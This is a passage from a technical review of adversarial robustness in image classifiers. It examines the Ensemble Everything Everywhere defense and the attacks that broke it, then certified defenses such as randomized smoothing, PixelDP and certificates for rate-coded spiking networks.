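*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) has a closer connection to biology, since its input stage is based on the eye. Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, which are usually thought to keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that these movements also make vision more robust. The design also draws on the retina, whose resolution and color sensitivity decline away from the center of gaze, so a moving eye sees an object with varying amounts of blur and color.

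They described random jitter and noise as biological too, but they did not model the variability of spike counts, and they added the noise to pixels rather than neurons. The defense therefore tests eye-inspired randomness more than the kind of neural noise used in VOneNet.

The defense makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It enlarges them to a common size and stacks them, so the classifier receives 12 color channels instead of three. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.1 in one description and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the smaller value is about three times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

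The low-resolution copies make some attacks harder. Each pixel in the 4 × 4 copy is the average of an 8 × 8 block of the original. Averaging shrinks a change about eightfold if the attacker raises and lowers those 64 pixels at random, but a change that raises the whole block isn't reduced. Successful attacks therefore need large, smooth patterns, which can look more like real objects than ordinary adversarial noise does.

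Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw such patterns when they attacked the network, and took them as evidence of robustness. One attack divided a pear into two apples, and another gave a cloud the outline of a snowy mountain. But these demonstrations allowed changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit. The images show that the gradient contains recognizable features, but they don't rule out smaller, less recognizable attacks.

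### Combining the layers with CrossMax

The defense also makes a separate prediction from each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that an attack on the final layer left the predictions of most earlier layers largely intact. An attack on an early or middle layer likewise mainly affected nearby layers. In each of these experiments, the layer under direct attack fell to 0% accuracy. These results are a reason to combine layers, but they do not rule out a single image change that fools them together.

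Averaging the layers' scores would let one very confident layer outvote the others. CrossMax prevents this in three steps:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over predictors, or the third-highest score when the predictors are layers of one network.

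Fort and Lakshminarayanan based the last step on Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the following example, an attacker has completely fooled one of three predictors.

| Predictor | Cat score | Dog score | Cat after subtraction | Dog after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C, under attack | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
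| Combined score | 3.0 (mean) | 8.3 (mean) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) |

The mean gives dog because of predictor C, while CrossMax still gives cat. To change CrossMax's result, the attacker has to fool predictor B as well.

CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful. In the example, small changes to predictors A and C do not affect the combined scores, so the gradient comes entirely from B. If B's dog score rises or falls enough, the gradient comes from another predictor instead and suddenly changes direction. With dozens of layers, each attack step may work against only a few of them and undo progress against others. An attacker can avoid this by computing gradients through the plain average of the scores, which always includes every layer.

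### What AutoAttack measured

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. They then ran the "rand" version of AutoAttack at 8/255. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results without adversarial training. Its third column gives the accuracy after AutoAttack's last attack, and the fourth gives the robust accuracy they reported.

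| Version | Clean | After the last attack | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy multi-resolution input only | 89.17% | 21.88% | 41.44% |
| With CrossMax over layers | 87.14% | 43.75% | 53.12% |
| With CrossMax over three training checkpoints | 91.06% | 59.38% | 67.97% |
| With CrossMax over three multi-layer networks | 90.20% | 68.75% | 71.88% |

On CIFAR-10, the best version nearly matched the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which had 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 48.16%, compared with 42.67% for the leader. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about four points.

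The difference between the last two columns suggests a problem with the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described robust accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network. For the network with only the noisy input, AutoAttack failed on 21.88% of images, but the network classified 41.44% correctly when they went back through it. This is probably because AutoAttack stops at the first error, even if it happened by chance. That probably also inflated the noisy VOneNet's score on CIFAR-10.

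These results do not isolate the effect of noise, because even the simplest version combines it with several resolutions, shifts and color changes. Adding CrossMax aggregation over layers and then over three networks raised reported accuracy by about 30 points.

In a separate experiment, CrossMax raised measured robustness without any noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ordinary 18-layer networks and ran two of AutoAttack's attacks on the ensemble. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 4% when they took the median of the networks' scores and 22% when they used full CrossMax. Averaging the gradient over noise draws would not help an attacker here, because the networks contain no randomness.

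Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for accidental gradient masking by replacing the final step of CrossMax with an ordinary mean. On a CIFAR-100 network with some adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They found this reassuring because robustness did not collapse, but one would also expect a drop like this if the replaced step had been obstructing the attack. The version with the mean still had noisy inputs, so the experiment could not rule out masking by the noise either.

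### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a test of whether an attack is strong enough to trust. They changed the network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, and a good attack should find it.

For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge.
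2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to put the clean image and inner points in one class and the edge points in the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it does not.
5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the percentage of images on which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues required at least 95%. They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack, because if random guessing can pass the test, passing it is little evidence that the attack works.

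The test by Zimmermann and colleagues flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses. In one case, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they froze these statistics and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples 100% of the time, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

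A high score is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. One flawed evaluation passed because its mistake lay outside the attack algorithm. It attacked the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's error on images that were already misclassified. The test missed this mistake because the modified network always classifies the clean image correctly. The test also has to be adapted to defenses without a single linear last layer, such as ensembles.

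Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran a test with planted adversarial examples on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The pass rate was 60%, meaning the attack missed a known adversarial example on 40% of images, so a failed attack was poor evidence of robustness. Planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this does not mean that 40% of the measured robustness was false.

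Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also plotted how the loss changes as a test image moves a short distance in two directions. Sharp peaks and flat areas in such a plot mean the gradient is useful for only a tiny step. They concluded that both the randomness and the ensembling caused severe gradient masking.

### Accuracy under the corrected attack

The current figures come from the paper's revised version, published in February 2025. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues combined standard techniques for adaptive attacks, including simplified gradients and averaging over noise, at the usual budget of 8/255.

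| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The adaptive attack eliminated 82% of the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. The remaining 13.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing, so the defense may have some real robustness. That accuracy is still less than a third of the 42.67% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan cited for the best adversarially trained network.

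Averaging over more noise draws, up to 100 per step in the tests, also strengthened the attack, whereas averaging could not make the attack on SAP succeed. But noise cannot explain all of the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. CrossMax had made even noise-free networks harder to attack, and averaging over noise would not have smoothed out its sudden changes of gradient. The result is therefore strong evidence against the complete defense but weaker evidence about noisy inputs alone.

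This result is also evidence that recognizable attack images don't prove a network is robust. This network's gradients pointed toward features people could recognize, yet it was still vulnerable to attacks within the usual perturbation budget.

### A bug in the first attack

The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that this attack did not stay within its own constraints.

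The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured each new round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes accumulated. When Fort reran the code, the largest pixel change was 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, and one image he examined had a clearly visible change of about 83/255.

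Fort discovered the problem in December 2024, when his own version of the attack, which tracked the total change, gave different results. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the first and senior authors, acknowledged the mistake within days. A simple check that no pixel in the final image differed from the original by more than the budget would have caught it.

Both attacks contained a mistake that made the defense look weaker than it was. The attackers tested the wrong network for SAP and used input changes that were too large for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The corrected attacks still broke both defenses, although Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept more accuracy than first reported. In both cases, researchers found the error by examining the attackers' code.

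### Fort's reply

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defense, which combined all 54 layers used in the original paper, whereas the first version of the attack had targeted a smaller demonstration model. With the budget properly enforced, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. His January 2025 note is the latest known reply from the defense's developers. It predates the corrected attack, so his figure does not show how the 54-layer version would fare against that attack.

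Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network's new answers, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If a change of 8/255 makes an image look like another class to people, the network is arguably right to change its answer.

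Two selected images cannot show how often this happens. CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognize even without an attack, especially when people must choose from a short list. A better test would show people a random sample of clean and attacked images, with the full list of classes, and count how often the attack changed their answers. It should include images made by attacking adversarially trained networks, because any attack that fools people should count in those networks' favor too.

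## Randomized smoothing: noise with a proven guarantee

Every robust accuracy given so far depends on the attack used, and a better attack may lower it. Randomized smoothing uses noise to give a guarantee that doesn't depend on an attack. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to prove that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. The noise is usually added to the pixels, with the same variance for every image. The proof also works for noise inside a network, but it is much harder when the variance depends on the image, as with Poisson-like noise.

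### A majority vote and its certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. They start with any classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability that f chooses this class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer after any change to the image with an L2 length below

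$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.32.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attack δ moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. All we know about f is that it chooses the correct class on a fraction $p_A$ of the first cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the classifier that fits this fact but does worst on the second cloud. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, it gives the wrong class to the points that are most likely under the second cloud relative to the first. For two Gaussians with the same variance, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to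 δ, and it chooses the correct class on the attacked image with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as the change is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which equals R when $p_B = 1-p_A$. In the example, the correct class keeps at least 68% of the votes after a change of length 0.2, and may fall to 50% at 0.32. The overlap bound from the speech experiments also holds for any classifier, but here it guarantees a majority only for changes up to length 0.26. Cohen and colleagues proved that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R.

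The guarantee is much weaker against L∞ attacks. An L∞ change of a given size has a greater L2 length in a larger image, so an L2 radius of 0.32 covers every L∞ change up to about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2/255 on an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. Other noise distributions do not solve the problem. Experiments in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that they improved on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor for norms above L2.

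### Why obfuscation cannot produce the guarantee

The certificate depends only on how often f predicts each class under noise. The proof uses no gradients, and f may be discontinuous or even random. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property. A defense does not enlarge its certified radius by shattering or randomizing its gradients, because a large radius requires the network to predict the same class on nearly all noisy copies of the input.

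Since nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and guess the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

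A certificate can therefore be wrong, but only with a small, known probability. It also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the radius can still make the vote so close that a classifier using a limited number of copies often abstains.

The certificate measures how robust the voted classifier is, not how much the noise added to that robustness. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing changes no predictions and that R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The noise adds no robustness in that case, as in Gao and colleagues' example with a single input number. But their broader argument, that a network loses its protection as it learns to tolerate noise, does not apply to smoothing, because a network that recognizes noisy copies more reliably has a higher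 $p_A$ and thus a larger guarantee. Cohen and colleagues train the base network on noisy images for this reason.

### Certified and clean accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Apart from the small sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet.

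| Dataset | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% |

The zeros come from the number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Larger radii need stronger noise, which lowers clean accuracy.

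VOneResNet50, which is also based on ResNet50, had 71.7% clean accuracy and 44.3% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.6. The smoothed ResNet50 with σ = 0.25 had about 5 points lower clean accuracy, but a certified accuracy of 49% at a slightly smaller radius. The certified figure is a lower bound on the smoothed network's true robust accuracy, whereas the PGD figure is an upper bound on VOneResNet50's.

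Later work improved the results by removing most of the noise before classification. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a generative model cleans each noisy copy in one step, and a strong classifier then labels it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this approach on ImageNet with 10,000 copies per image and compared it with their own method, which chooses σ separately for each image.

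| Noise level | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing σ for each image gives a single network some protection at every radius, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at radii up to 1.5. With σ fixed at 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is higher than VOneResNet50's measured accuracy at 0.6, and clean accuracy is higher too. Much of the improvement probably comes from model size, since the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports even higher certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using a classifier trained to handle the denoiser's errors in estimating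 the noise.

Certificates remain weak at the budget that most CIFAR-10 defenses use, which allows L∞ changes of up to 8/255. An L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover all of these changes, and the best network in Sun and colleagues' main comparison had a certified accuracy of 8.83% at a radius of 1.75. This is a harsh test, because the L2 ball also contains many changes that an L∞ attacker may not make.

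### PixelDP: noise after an early layer

The first certificate of this kind to scale to ImageNet allowed noise inside the network. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from a method for protecting personal records. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its output. PixelDP, their defense, treats the pixels as the records. If A is the noisy network and x and x′ are two images within the attack budget, the noise must ensure that

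$$P(A(x)\in S)\le e^{\lambda}P(A(x')\in S)+\gamma$$

for every set S of outputs. Small values of λ and γ mean that the two images are hard to tell apart. The prediction is provably safe if the average score of the top class exceeds $e^{2\lambda}$ times the runner-up's score plus $(1+e^{\lambda})\gamma$.

The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity Δ of the layers before the noise. Δ is the largest change in those layers' output per unit of change in the image. For a linear layer and L2 changes, Δ is the layer's largest singular value, and setting negative outputs to zero does not raise it. The guarantee covers everything computed after the noise, as long as no connection bypasses the noise. Sensitivity is hard to bound tightly across many layers, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early.

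Δ also has to stay fixed during training. Otherwise, the network learns to scale up its first layer until the noise no longer matters. In practice, the network must be trained with noise, because networks trained without it had almost no certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, PixelDP lowered the clean accuracy of a large network from 77.5% to 68.3% and certified 59% of images against L2 changes of up to 0.09. Stronger noise lowered clean accuracy to 57.7% and certified 40% of images at 0.2. These radii are small partly because PixelDP's proof gives a weaker bound than Cohen and colleagues' formula. With σ = 0.25, a sensitivity Δ of 1, and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, PixelDP's condition certifies a radius of about 0.10, while their formula certifies 0.32. Their formula also works for noise added after an early layer if one divides the radius by Δ.

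VOneNet's front end is well suited to this kind of guarantee. Its Gabor filters are fixed, so training cannot scale them up to outweigh the noise, and their sensitivity needs to be computed only once. The simple cells do not increase this sensitivity, and each complex cell shrinks any change in its pair of filter outputs by at least a factor of √2. Later layers receive only the noisy responses. The certificate would therefore apply directly to a majority vote over noisy runs of the version that Dapello and colleagues built with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every unit.

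The radius might be small, though, because VOneNet has 512 overlapping channels and a single change to the image can shift many of them together. If the noise and the vote stay the same, doubling the number of similar filters raises the sensitivity by a factor of √2 and shrinks the radius by the same factor. This is consistent with the finding that VOneNets with fewer channels were more robust.

### When the variance depends on the image

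Cohen and colleagues' proof compares two Gaussians with the same variance. With VOneNet's usual noise, an attack that raises a unit's mean response from μ to μ + δ also raises its variance from μ to μ + δ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how easily someone could tell the two distributions apart. For small δ it is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2\mu}+\frac{\delta^2}{4\mu^2}.$$

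The first term comes from the shift in the mean and would be the same if the variance were fixed at μ. The second comes from the change in variance and is 1/(2μ) times as large. This ratio is one eighth for a unit with a mean of 4 spikes. At VOneNet's average response of 0.324 spikes, it is 1.5, so the noise level carries more information about the perturbation than the mean does. For a unit at the spontaneous level of 0.073 spikes, it is almost seven.

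True Poisson spike counts have only the first term, so VOneNet's Gaussian noise hides small changes less well than Poisson noise with the same mean and variance would. The later layers may never learn to use the variance, but a certificate has to hold for any later layers.

The problem grows with the number of noisy values. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) studied pixel noise whose σ varies from image to image. If σ is smaller at the attacked image, the worst classifier gives the wrong class to everything inside a large ball, instead of having a flat boundary, because the noise added to the attacked image is noticeably shorter. The length of a noise vector with 3,072 values varies by only about 1.3% from draw to draw, so a 5% change in σ is easy to detect.

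As a result, when $p_A$ is 0.999 on CIFAR-10, Súkeník and colleagues cannot certify any attacked image whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original image's σ, however close the two images are. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. For an input with about 1.6 million values, the number of noisy units in VOneNet, the same formula gives 99.8%. This figure is only a rough guide, because VOneNet changes each unit's variance separately instead of one shared σ.

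The usual proof requires the clean and attacked images to share one noise distribution, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some methods with input-dependent noise overlook this. Sun and colleagues meet the requirement by letting σ take only a few values. One smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays constant within some radius. A second classifies the image with that σ and certifies its own radius, and the final certificate is the smaller of the two. This solution does not fit Poisson-like noise, which changes continuously with every response.

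A different proof could still cover Poisson-like noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee for any two noise distributions. The divergences of independent units add up. Pinsker's inequality shows that a total divergence of D can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(D/2), so a class that wins 90% of passes keeps its majority while D is below 0.32. If every VOneNet unit had the average response, this would allow a combined L2 shift of about 0.29 spikes across all units, compared with 0.73 for Gaussian noise of the same size and fixed variance. The gap is partly due to Pinsker's inequality not being tight. A combined shift of 0.29 spikes, spread evenly over 1.6 million units, is about 0.0002 spikes in each, so the guarantee would probably cover only tiny changes to the image.

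### Certificates for spiking inputs

Spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through all-or-nothing spikes, offer a more direct test of biological noise. In rate coding, a pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1 produces a spike with probability x at each of T time steps. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2024) proved a guarantee for this noise even though its variance, x(1 − x), depends on the image.

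Their proof for one time step uses the fact that each class's probability is a linear function of any one pixel's spike probability. The slope is the difference between the class's probability with that spike and without it, so it is at most 1 in absolute value. If the brightness changes add up to less than $(p_A-p_B)/2$, the leading class stays ahead. The certificate therefore uses the L1 norm, and its radius cannot exceed 0.5.

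Mukhoty and colleagues divided this radius by $T\,3^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Their main experiments used four steps, so the divisor was 108. On CIFAR-10, they certified 72.5% of images at a radius of 0.1/108 and 37.0% at 0.45/108. The second radius is just large enough to allow a change of 1/255 in one color value.

They suspected that dividing by 108 was too pessimistic, and a simple argument shows that dividing by T is enough. The T spikes from a pixel are independent, so one can treat them as T separate inputs, each with a slope of at most 1. Changing the pixel's brightness changes all T spike probabilities equally, so the total slope is at most T. With four steps, all the certified radii become 27 times larger, and the 37.0% figure holds for a change of 28/255 to one color value. This is still much smaller than the changes made by the usual attacks. Changing every color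 value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 has an L1 length of 12, over a hundred times the certified 0.11.

The same network kept 37.7% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using a vote over ten passes for each image. No certificate comes close to covering that budget, so a stronger attack could lower the figure.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RSC-SNN*, call rate coding and Gaussian smoothing conceptually equivalent because both keep the average input unchanged and produce similar internal responses. But they show that an attack changes the covariance of the noise in rate coding only, and Cohen and colleagues' proof requires that covariance to stay fixed. They tested their own spiking networks, which use Gaussian input noise, with attacks instead of certificates. When the attack averaged gradients over the noise, one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.94% to 48.93%.

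Rate coding also lowers clean accuracy. In Mukhoty and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network that received exact pixel values classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, while the rate-coded network classified 79.6% correctly with one pass and 83.2% with ten. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this tradeoff with an adjustable encoding that ranges from random spikes to nearly exact values.

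### The cost of many passes

VOneNet and most other brain-inspired networks classify an image in one pass, while randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 passes took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on their hardware. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 passes, it took 0.15 seconds per image, and the smoothed network was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 passes, it took 15 seconds, and the network was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

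PixelDP needed about 25 passes to choose a class, which took three times as long as an ordinary prediction, and 300 passes to certify it, which took 42 times as long. Diffusion-denoised smoothing runs a large denoiser on every noisy copy. Sun and colleagues' method took 14 seconds to process 10,000 copies of one small CIFAR-10 image, or 23 seconds when it also chose σ.

Fewer passes also shrink the certified radius. If all copies agree, 100,000 passes can certify a radius of 3.8σ, 10,000 passes 3.2σ, and 100 passes only 1.5σ.

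A network that answers in one pass could still have a guarantee if its noise has a fixed variance. The formula for the worst classifier gives the lowest possible chance that a single noisy pass is right after an attack. In the first example, where $p_A$ is 0.9 and the radius is 0.32, a single pass is right at least 74% of the time after a change half as large as the radius. An evaluator could estimate $p_A$ for every test image with many passes, then average the resulting lower limits to get a guaranteed single-pass accuracy on the test set. The deployed network would still need only one pass per image, since the extra passes would be run once, during evaluation.
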